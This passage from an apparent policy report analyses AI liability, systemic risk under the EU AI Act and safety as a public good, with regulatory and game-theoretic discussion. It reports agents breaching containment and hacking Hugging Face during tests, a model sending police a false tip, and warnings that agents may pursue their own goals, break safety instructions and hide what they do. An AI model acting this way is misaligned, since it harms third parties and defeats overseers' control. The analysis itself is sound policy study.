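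Today the money comes from the industry. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress would decide what to do about any damage beyond it. Operators also give up some of their usual legal defences after a serious accident, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The insurance paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the accident at Three Mile Island.

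Under this arrangement, every operator pays for one operator's accident, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. Sharing liability in a similar way could give frontier AI developers the same incentive. But there are few of them, and if five companies each promised $50 billion, the total would be $250 billion, about 3 percent of the $8 trillion in the example.

The cap also undermines the economic purpose of liability. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. An American operator would not have to pay most of the cost of a disaster that size, so its costs do not reflect the full risk. Congress accepted this because it wanted nuclear power plants built. To keep them safe, it relied on a federal regulator that licenses and inspects every reactor, rather than on liability.

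Insurers have become wary of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related harm. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, attributes some of the legal difficulty to foreseeability and causation, because models are opaque and can fail unpredictably.

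Insurers also risk receiving many claims at once, because many businesses use the same few models. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 million loss in a given year, can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million. If every customer uses the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer may receive no claims for centuries and then $10 billion of claims in a single year. The long-run average is the same, but only an insurer with $10 billion to spare would survive that year.

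Insurers may exclude AI from their policies because they consider it dangerous, or only because they lack the data to set a price, so exclusions are ambiguous evidence of risk. They also create a problem for legislators, because a law requiring insurance would amount to a ban if no insurer would sell the cover. That outcome would be acceptable to anyone who thinks a system should not exist if nobody will insure it.

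### The "liability shield"

In September 2026 liability became central to American AI policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together in an essay published on 12 September. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they build, and warned against exempting them. On 21 September he told CNBC that the laboratories had announced a 10 percent chance of destroying the world and then asked for a "liability shield" (Pringle, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*, 2026).

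Amodei's essay had instead requested a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety, as Wright reported in *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (2026). Such a waiver would protect companies from claims that they had colluded, but not from claims by people their systems injured.

Bessent's suspicion had some basis in another company's actions. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to exempt developers from liability for certain "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. That would be a liability shield in the ordinary sense, covering the kind of disaster that developers already have too little financial reason to prevent. But OpenAI had backed the bill months before Amodei's essay, and the antitrust waiver was a separate request. OpenAI's policy chief said in September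 that the company did not think a waiver was necessary.

The administration used liability as an argument against new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argued that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. President Trump said that the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand. Roll Call reported that AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House on 29 September, and that Trump called the commitments "morally binding".

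On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and said it would not tolerate delay. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The reporting requirement looks a lot like a new rule, but the task force did not specify the consequences of breaking it, and companies cannot look up what it covers.

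Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected to choosing between liability and regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but points out that commercial aviation has both liability and regulation, and needs both. He had made the same argument to Senator Josh Hawley at a hearing in 2023. Hawley had suggested letting people sue instead, arguing that agencies tend to end up serving the companies they regulate. When Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more, Hawley answered that the threat of one is powerful in itself.

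Both points are sound. Companies that expect to be sued often change their behaviour long before any verdict, but that expectation depends on knowing roughly what the law is. If the first important ruling on AI agents takes ten years, developers will spend those years guessing what they could be liable for.

Weil thinks the great advantage of liability is that the company, which knows most about its system, has to work out how to make it safe, so the government does not need to know how. His preference for liability does not commit him to the administration's position. He does not object to adding safety rules, provided Congress states that following them does not protect a company from lawsuits. Without that statement, a judge may decide that a federal rule replaces state liability law.

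Scholars also disagree about whether states should be free to develop AI liability law. In 2025 the legal scholar Kevin Frazier supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation, arguing that varying state liability rules would hold back innovation and disadvantage small developers. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that a moratorium would leave a regulatory vacuum. Frazier's concern about small developers is reasonable for rules that cover every chatbot, but it is a much weaker objection to strict liability for catastrophes caused by the most powerful models, which small developers generally do not train.

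### Who answers for an agent

The administration's preference for existing law depends on that law covering AI agents, which several experts doubt. The main federal hacking statute requires intent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether developers have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

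The word "agent" complicates liability for AI because it suggests that an AI agent is legally like an employee. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, and an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits at work. The Institute for Law and AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the employer is liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, and software currently has no legal duties to breach. Giving AI agents duties of their own is one way to fill this gap.

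*A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reports the view of Deborah DeMott, a leading authority on the law of agency, that an AI agent is a tool that a developer creates and a user deploys, and is not the legal agent of either. Its ability to work independently makes no legal difference. On this view, the victim of a hacking agent should ask who was careless with the tool, as after any other accident with a machine. Courts can use this approach today, but it does not solve the problem of the careful developer whose agent does harm anyway.

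Several companies may also be liable for the same injury. Suppose one company trains a model, another adapts it for hospitals and a third sells it. Weil says an injured patient might be able to sue all three. In many states, she could collect the full amount from any liable company, which could then recover the others' shares from them. Some states let her collect only each company's own share. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which cannot test or repair the underlying model. Such a contract can determine which company finally pays, but it cannot limit the rights of a patient who never signed it.

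Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* is sceptical of some of liability's supporters but similarly asks whether a user, such as a small business with no technical expertise, should bear the cost of an error it could not have prevented. Economists would usually put the liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. That is normally the developer when the model is flawed, but it may well be the user when a business gives an agent its banking passwords and ignores the warnings.

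Two proposals in Congress would settle some of these questions. The Hawley-Murphy bill would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' ability to hack. Hawley had described it as making users liable for reckless deployment. On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which according to Stanciuc would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue.

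Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, a company like Hugging Face would need to show that OpenAI's limits were unreasonable, and OpenAI's decision to test models without many of their usual protections would be good evidence of that. Under Trahan's draft, it would mainly need to show that OpenAI's agents caused the harm, which OpenAI has admitted. Strict liability would help a plaintiff most if the developer had done everything experts recommended.

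Paul Ohm, the law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, thinks civil courts could already hold companies accountable under consumer protection and state liability law, because judges have adapted old principles to new situations for centuries. He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

Sam Altman's suggestion of a liability framework for cyberattacks by AI does not yet show support for either bill. The nuclear industry valued the Price-Anderson Act, also a liability framework, largely because it capped liability. A framework could make developers more or less careful, depending on whether it raises or lowers what they expect to pay.

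Neither proposal had changed the law by the end of October, when Weil (2026) again called for reform in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*. In November, an article that Factkeepers republished as *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argued that strict liability would move risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues from AI.

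### Before the harm and after it

Liability applies only after someone has suffered harm, and even strict liability requires the victim to discover the harm and identify who caused it. The organisations that Anthropic contacted about intrusions by its models had not noticed them. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion but could not tell whose agents were involved.

Large damages for near misses could make this worse. Weil's scheme would turn the blame-free reports that safety researchers want into evidence for potentially ruinous claims. A developer might respond by making its systems safer, or by disclosing less about their failures. It might also focus on preventing the small, embarrassing incidents that lead to lawsuits and do little about the rarer failures that could kill people. Weil recognises this danger, which is why he wants the extra damages to depend heavily on whether preventing the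 small harm would also reduce the large risk.

*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the opposite approach, in which the state offers companies immunity from liability in exchange for independent audits and disclosure. Immunity could encourage openness, but it removes the price on harm that liability is meant to create. A compromise would be to make hiding an incident much more expensive than reporting one.

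The economist Robin Hanson has more confidence in liability than most people who write about AI catastrophe. He thinks a sudden takeover by a self-improving machine is unlikely, and that compulsory insurance and damages are a sensible way to prepare for it anyway. In a 2023 blog post, *Foom Liability*, he suggested the formula

D = (M + H) × F^N,

where D is the damages, H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that policymakers choose, with F greater than 1. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, including that the system improved itself, deceived people, resisted its owners or stole property.

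A plaintiff could argue that the Hugging Face breach involved at least four of Hanson's signs: the system acted as an agent, it deceived people, its owner monitored it poorly, and it took things belonging to others. If F were 2, four signs would make the damages 16 times the sum of M and H. A jury could apply this more easily than Weil's formula, because counting warning signs does not require estimating the probability of extinction. However, the result need not reflect how large the risk was. A different F would give very different damages, and the formula provides no basis for choosing F.

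Both schemes depend on smaller accidents happening first. People who fear a sudden takeover usually reply that there may not be any, because a system that understood its situation might behave well until it could no longer be stopped. Courts would then have no near miss to punish. Weil accepts that his proposal would work poorly if developers expect such warnings to be rare. In the incidents of 2026, agents from two companies broke into other people's computers while still far from able to overpower anyone. This is evidence against the idea that AI systems will give no warning at all, though it does not show that a more capable system would be equally clumsy.

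Liability also depends on defendants responding to financial loss. *The Limits of Liability* (Weil, 2024) notes that the law shields many governments from lawsuits, and that officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss. If a government nationalised the leading laboratories, the threat of damages would do little to restrain them.

Competition between companies is a more immediate difficulty. American liability law would apply to every American developer, so a careful company would be at less of a disadvantage against a reckless domestic rival than it is now. But foreign developers would often be beyond the reach of American courts. At Hawley's hearing, his fellow Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst repeatedly raised the need to stay ahead of China. A company that believes the first superintelligence will bring it enormous wealth may also accept a risk of bankruptcy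 that would deter an ordinary business.

Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony published by openparliament.ca that liability was slightly outside his field but could be a useful tool. He doubted that legislators could deal with general-purpose systems one industry at a time, because the same model may help someone discover a drug, hack a computer or make a dangerous biological compound. He therefore thought it made sense for developers to bear some liability for what they release. But he did not think this would remove the incentive to race towards superintelligence, which is the danger his institute most wants governments to address.

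## Systemic risk, from banking to the EU AI Act

An insurer whose customers all rely on the same AI model could face thousands of claims at once. Bank regulators have dealt with similar dangers for decades and call them systemic risk. In finance, the term means the risk that one failure spreads and disables the whole system. The EU borrowed the term for its AI Act but gave it a different meaning.

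### How banks fail together

Much of the research on systemic risk goes back to the bank runs of the 1930s, when the collapse of local banks brought down others. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites Kaufman and Scott's definition of systemic risk as the risk of a breakdown in an entire system rather than in its individual parts. The definition in EU financial law also includes that the disruption could seriously harm the wider economy.

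The best-known mechanism is contagion, in which a bank that cannot repay its debts ruins the banks that lent to it. Banks that owe one another nothing can also fail together if they have a common exposure, meaning they all hold the same kind of asset. In 2007 and 2008 that asset was securities built from American mortgages.

Some institutions have so many connections to others that governments are afraid to let them fail. When the United States allowed the investment bank Lehman Brothers to go bankrupt in September 2008, banks largely stopped lending to one another. The day after the bankruptcy, the government rescued the insurer AIG, which had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities. A firm that expects to be rescued has less reason to be careful, because taxpayers would bear part of its losses.

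Regulators therefore try to strengthen the system as well as each firm in it. The most connected banks must hold extra capital, and supervisors test every large bank against the same hypothetical recession. Unlike liability, these rules apply whether or not a bank has done anything wrong.

### Twenty banks and one model

Suppose 20 banks each use an AI model to decide who gets a loan. In any year, each bank's model has a 1 in 50 chance of making mistakes bad enough to bankrupt the bank. The economy could cope with losing four banks in a year, but not five.

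If every bank has built its own model and the mistakes are independent, the chance of losing at least five banks in one year is

Σ C(20, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of 20. This comes to about 1 in 26,000. If all 20 banks buy the same model, its mistakes bankrupt them all together, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 50. Each bank is exactly as safe as before, so an inspector who examined their finances one at a time would notice nothing. But a collapse of the system has become about 500 times more likely.

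The damage can also reach banks that avoided the model. Suppose only 12 of the 20 banks use it, and each of the 20 has assets of €100 billion and debts of €95 billion. The 12 failing banks sell their corporate bonds to raise cash, which pushes the price down by 30 percent. Each of the other eight holds €20 billion of the same bonds, so it loses €6 billion. That is more than the €5 billion by which its assets exceeded its debts, so all eight become insolvent even though their own models worked.

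The model in this example need not be powerful. A simple credit-scoring program would do.

### Warnings from financial authorities

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system as a whole, described several ways AI could threaten it. Banks that use similar models and data might misjudge the same borrowers, and trading programs might all sell the same assets in a crisis. Many firms might come to depend on a few suppliers that they could not quickly replace. The committee also considered a trading model that learns that turmoil is profitable and acts to cause it. Like the machine in the superintelligence account, this model would pursue its goal by means nobody wanted, but it could do so while being far from superintelligent.

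The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, reported in October 2025 that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring these dangers and often lacked the data to do so. The following month EU financial supervisors listed 19 technology companies that they would oversee directly because so many financial firms rely on them. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. In January 2026 a committee of MPs accused British regulators of taking a wait-and-see approach and asked them to run AI-specific stress tests.

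The Bank of England is separately concerned about the share prices of AI companies, which it considered stretched in October 2025. A crash in those shares could hurt many investors at once, even if every model worked perfectly.

Earlier crises have shown that these mechanisms are real, but the Financial Stability Board's complaint about missing data suggests that nobody can yet say how much AI adds to them.

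### The AI Act's definition

The AI Act applies the term to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 3(65), as Hacker and colleagues read it, a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

1. It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
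3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build with it.

Since nobody can measure all this for every new model, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need about four months to do that many. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its number of business users. Hacker and colleagues argue that a powerful model should count only if it also poses a systemic risk, because near-perfect safeguards might remove the danger. The Act's wording is less clear about this.

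A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Regulators presume that companies that sign and follow it meet the parts of the Act it covers. During the drafting, participants disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal attention to fundamental rights. The final code names four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign must also look for other systemic risks, but these four get most of the attention.

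The Act therefore defines systemic risk mainly by what a model can do, whereas finance defines it by the connections between institutions. The credit-scoring program that ruined 20 banks would not meet the Act's definition. Other parts of the Act regulate credit scoring as a high-risk use, but regardless of how many banks depend on the same program. A very powerful model with few customers could easily qualify as a systemic risk. The third condition partly resembles the older financial idea because it concerns how harm spreads, although down a supply chain rather than from one failing firm to the next.

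Hacker and colleagues consider the focus on single models a conceptual error that contradicts decades of research. That seems too strong as a complaint about vocabulary, since legislators may define a term as they like, and a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous however few firms use it. The practical complaint is better, because a reader who knows "systemic risk" from banking would expect the regulator to find out how many institutions rely on one model, and the Act gives the regulator little reason to do so.

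"Loss of control" comes from the superintelligence account. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, defined it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The definition appears in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's brief on OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Because the EU included loss of control in the code, a company that signs it must assess this risk whether or not its managers believe in superintelligence.

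The panel's most immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It also warned that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders, which is close to the financial meaning of systemic risk. The breach fits that warning only partly, because agents passed through one company's systems to reach another's but no company's collapse brought down the next.

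### Two laws and three harms

The EU had already used the term "systemic risk" in its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act lists four groups of systemic risks to assess: illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to elections, public debate and security; and harm to public health, children and victims of gender-based violence. It gives no general definition of the term.

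Hacker and colleagues tested both laws on three harms. They also applied four criteria of their own, drawn from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems: how large the harm is, whether it damages society beyond the sum of individual injuries, whether it may be irreversible, and whether it can cascade unpredictably.

| Harm | Digital Services Act | AI Act | The researchers' own criteria |
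|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Systemic; the law mentions it explicitly | Probably systemic, though the evidence is mixed | Systemic |
| Hallucinations (false statements by AI models) | Systemic in some cases, when a large platform or search engine uses the model | Doubtful | Systemic when widespread |
| Environmental damage | Arguably systemic, through its effects on health and rights | Systemic, because the largest models use the most energy | Systemic |

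Which risks count as systemic under the AI Act depends on what it means for a risk to be "specific" to advanced models. Hardly any would qualify if the *kind* of risk had to be unique to these models, since older models can also discriminate or help with cyberattacks, but almost all would qualify if advanced models only had to pose the risk. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the law takes a middle position, under which a risk is specific to advanced models if they make it significantly greater. They would have preferred a broader rule, but guidelines from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models, point to the narrower one.

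On this reading, even a serious danger is not systemic if it is equally serious in old and new models. Hallucinations are hard to call specific to the best models because they become rarer as models improve. In one study that the paper cites, GPT-3.5 hallucinated 40 percent of the time and its successor, GPT-4, 29 percent. One can still argue that the risk is systemic because advanced models make false statements more convincing, so people are more likely to act on them.

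The evidence on discrimination is more mixed. Training can reduce the explicit bias of large models, but some studies find that implicit bias grows with size. Hacker and colleagues argue partly from the fact that advanced models are used more widely, which multiplies the effect of any bias they have. To satisfy the condition about the EU market, they add that biased hiring software puts workers in the wrong jobs and biased credit scoring keeps capital from people who could use it. They think the law should not require such an argument and would drop the market condition.

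They prefer the Digital Services Act because it does not tie systemic risk to the newest technology or to market effects. Under the AI Act, a model could lose its classification when a better one appears, even though its own risks had not changed. But their criteria may be too broad, since all three of their examples meet them. Emissions from data centres, for example, damage the climate by accumulating, without any failure spreading from one institution to another, and economists would call them an externality.

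The paper is more convincing about harms that arise when companies combine AI with a platform. Its example is Grok, a chatbot that produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. Testing the model alone would not show how quickly such images spread, and reviewing only the platform might not show how easily people can make them.

The Digital Services Act and the AI Act now overlap in practice, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises an analysis by the researcher Lena-Maria Böswald. She thinks the Digital Services Act should cover risks from ChatGPT's design and use, while the AI Act should cover how OpenAI builds its models. She also wants the two enforcement teams to share their assessments.

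### Catastrophes with no single cause

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the paper's three authors, has also questioned the usual picture of an AI catastrophe as one overwhelming event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, she calls such a catastrophe decisive; the standard case is a takeover by a superintelligence. She calls the other type accumulative. In this type, smaller harms gradually weaken economic and political institutions until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

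AI could make a disaster worse without outwitting humanity. Suppose, for example, that cloned voices have taught people to distrust phone calls, forged evidence has slowed the courts, and automated fraud has emptied many savings accounts. Then hackers shut down part of the electricity grid. The attack might once have caused a week of disruption, but now people ignore the government's instructions because they assume these are fake too.

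The accumulative account is easier to investigate than Bostrom's because people can already observe many of the component harms. It is much harder to say when those harms would add up to an existential risk. Societies also repair themselves, and if nobody specifies how many steps lead to collapse, almost any harm could count as one of them. The account gives good reasons to measure how harms interact, but it does not provide a probability of collapse.

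The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell reached a related conclusion by asking who would be accountable. Their paper *TASRA* (2023) sorts large-scale risks from AI into six types. In one type, many people build and use the systems that cause the harm, so no one is uniquely responsible. The paper's historical example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped about $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes. Prices largely recovered the same day.

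They also tell a fictional story in which companies hand more and more of their management to AI systems that trade mainly with one another. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to faster rivals. Over time the automated economy uses up resources that humans need to live, and by then nobody can stop it. This could happen even if every company had tested its own system and found that it did what its owners wanted.

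OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is not a good example of this type, because one company launched all the agents. But the flash crash shows that programs with narrow goals can produce an outcome none of their makers intended. After the crash, regulators made American exchanges pause trading in a share whose price moves too far too quickly. These pauses work without anyone having to find a culprit. But they depend on an exchange that can stop every trader at once, and nothing can do that for AI agents acting across the internet.

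### The first enforcement test

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can also ask for the source code. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

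The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which quotes him, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents before.

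In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' hacking. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office wanted to know about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. The Commission called these "loss-of-control incidents", although Anthropic had blamed its own cases mainly on the test set-up.

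On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced an investigation or found a breach of the law.

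#### Did OpenAI have to report it?

The Act requires makers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI reported the breach to the office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

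Unauthorised access to datasets and credentials could fall outside the duty, because it does not obviously fit the Act's definition of a serious incident. That definition covers death or serious injury to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice goes further by including serious cybersecurity breaches, which companies should report within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI has signed the code, but signing is voluntary.

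An agent that escapes its test environment but does no damage might trigger neither rule, though safety engineers would want to hear about such a near miss. Two lawyers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), had already called for better information sharing in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, using the Hugging Face breach as their example.

#### Does the Act apply before release?

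The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Since both companies' agents got out during tests, several lawyers think the Act doesn't cover the incidents. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in an interview quoted in The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) that the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of the most capable models. Bloomberg's sources suggested reconciling her view with the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

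The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents did reach the real world, but the phrase seems to refer to trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. Arnold and Llerena also report that the agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. If Sol was already on the European market, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that its duties for that model had not begun. The companies can reply that the versions under test lacked the usual safeguards, so customers never had access to them.

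The dispute arises partly because a dangerous capability exists as soon as a company has trained the model, but the Act grew out of product safety law, in which most duties begin when a product goes on sale. Bank supervisors do not have this problem because they oversee the bank itself and need not wait for it to launch a new kind of loan.

The companies may owe fines even if the tests were exempt. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers is punishable on its own.

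### Vagueness, discretion and blame

Critics complain that regulators treat systemic risk as something they will recognise when they see it. Hacker and colleagues describe what other researchers call a convergence problem, in which engineers, lawyers and social scientists can each model the same risk in reasonable but incompatible ways, and regulators have no principled method of choosing between them. The European Commission's own descriptions also vary. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds threats to fundamental rights to the four risks that the code names.

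A vague definition gives officials a lot of discretion. Some scholars think this raises constitutional concerns, because unelected officials decide which social harms matter enough to regulate. They contrast the AI Act with banking law, where supervisors have clearer mandates and agreed indicators. The comparison is a little unfair, because financial regulators developed many of those indicators after the 2008 crisis, when they had learned what to measure. AI regulators have had no comparable crisis, and a precise list written in 2024 might well have omitted agents that leave one another messages.

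The compute threshold, by contrast, is precise, but newer training methods and more efficient use of computing power have weakened the link between the number of operations used in training and what a model can do. Hacker and colleagues would separate two questions that the Act treats as one: what counts as a systemic risk, and which companies should bear the heaviest duties. Legislators could then exempt small developers from these duties to spare them the cost, without implying that their models are harmless. This is a sensible change, though a broader definition of systemic risk would also give officials more discretion.

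Discretion is also less useful to a regulator that lacks the staff to use it. In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the AI Office had only about 40 people in its safety unit, according to Uuk. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was not at the level he wanted. A small team that depends on companies for information may end up negotiating with them more than regulating them.

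The objection about blame is that when everyone contributes to a failure, everyone can blame someone else. In the example of the 20 banks, the supplier could say it never told them all to buy the same model, and each bank could say its own choice was reasonable. A court might find that nobody was careless. Financial regulators address this by assigning duties in advance, so that a bank must hold enough capital regardless of who causes the next crisis. The AI Act similarly makes a model's developer responsible for assessing and reducing its risks.

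But the developer's duties concern its own model, and no bank has to consider what the other 19 have bought, so someone would still have to count how many banks depend on the same supplier. The EU's financial supervisors have begun to do this for cloud computing, and they could add AI developers to their list without waiting for agreement on what systemic risk means in the AI Act.

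## AI safety as a public good

In the example of the 20 banks, a bank that paid for its own model would have made the whole economy safer. But it would have borne the full cost and received only a small part of the benefit, so it had little reason to do so. Economists call such a benefit a public good. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that frontier developers slow down together, partly because competition was pushing them to go too fast. Within a week, four consumers sued Anthropic and three other companies, alleging an illegal agreement between competitors.

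A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop others from benefiting. A flood wall protects a new house without protecting the old ones any less, and it protects residents who refused to pay for it. A film on a subscription service is non-rival but excludable, so a company can make money from it. Markets supply too little of a public good because people can benefit from it without paying.

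Some AI safety work is a public good. If a researcher publishes a way to tell when a model is deceiving its testers, every developer can use it at the same time. If one developer's caution prevents a catastrophe, it also protects that developer's competitors and people who have never used AI. Other safety work mainly benefits whoever pays for it, such as a hospital that buys a more accurate diagnostic program.

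### Five developers

Suppose five developers must each decide whether to spend several extra months testing their next model. Each delay costs the developer $3 billion and makes a disaster less likely, which is worth $1 billion to each of the five, including the one that delayed. A developer that delays alone spends $3 billion for a $1 billion benefit, so it loses $2 billion. If all five delay, each spends $3 billion for a $5 billion benefit, so each gains $2 billion.

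| Number of cautious developers | Result for each cautious developer | Result for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | – |

A developer ends up 2 better off by skipping the tests, whatever the other four do. Five developers that care only about their own results will therefore all skip them and get nothing, although each would have preferred that all five test. A fine of more than 2 for skipping would make testing the better choice. An agreement to test among only four developers would also leave them better off than no agreement, but the fifth would do best of all, and each of the four would be tempted to skip the tests too.

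One leading developer has announced a policy that suits this game. According to Lawfare, the developer expects to slow down or pause temporarily if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. The offer may be sincere, but it requires nothing of the developer if a competitor refuses.

The game is simpler than the real industry in two important ways. Developers release models repeatedly, so a company might be cautious this year to keep its rivals cautious next year. The table also covers only the developers and leaves out the public, which would suffer most of the harm from a disaster but would also wait longer for useful products if developers were cautious.

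### The race to be first

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a harsher situation in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which only one team can win. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* is the level of enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

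Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ. By letting the leader win, the follower expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It will stay behind as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest safety level that this limit allows. If its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, that level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Doubling the lead would reduce the chance to 20 percent, and reducing enmity to 0.2 instead would eliminate it.

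Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can increase the danger too, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities, because a team that knows exactly how far behind it is can work out how much safety it must give up to win.

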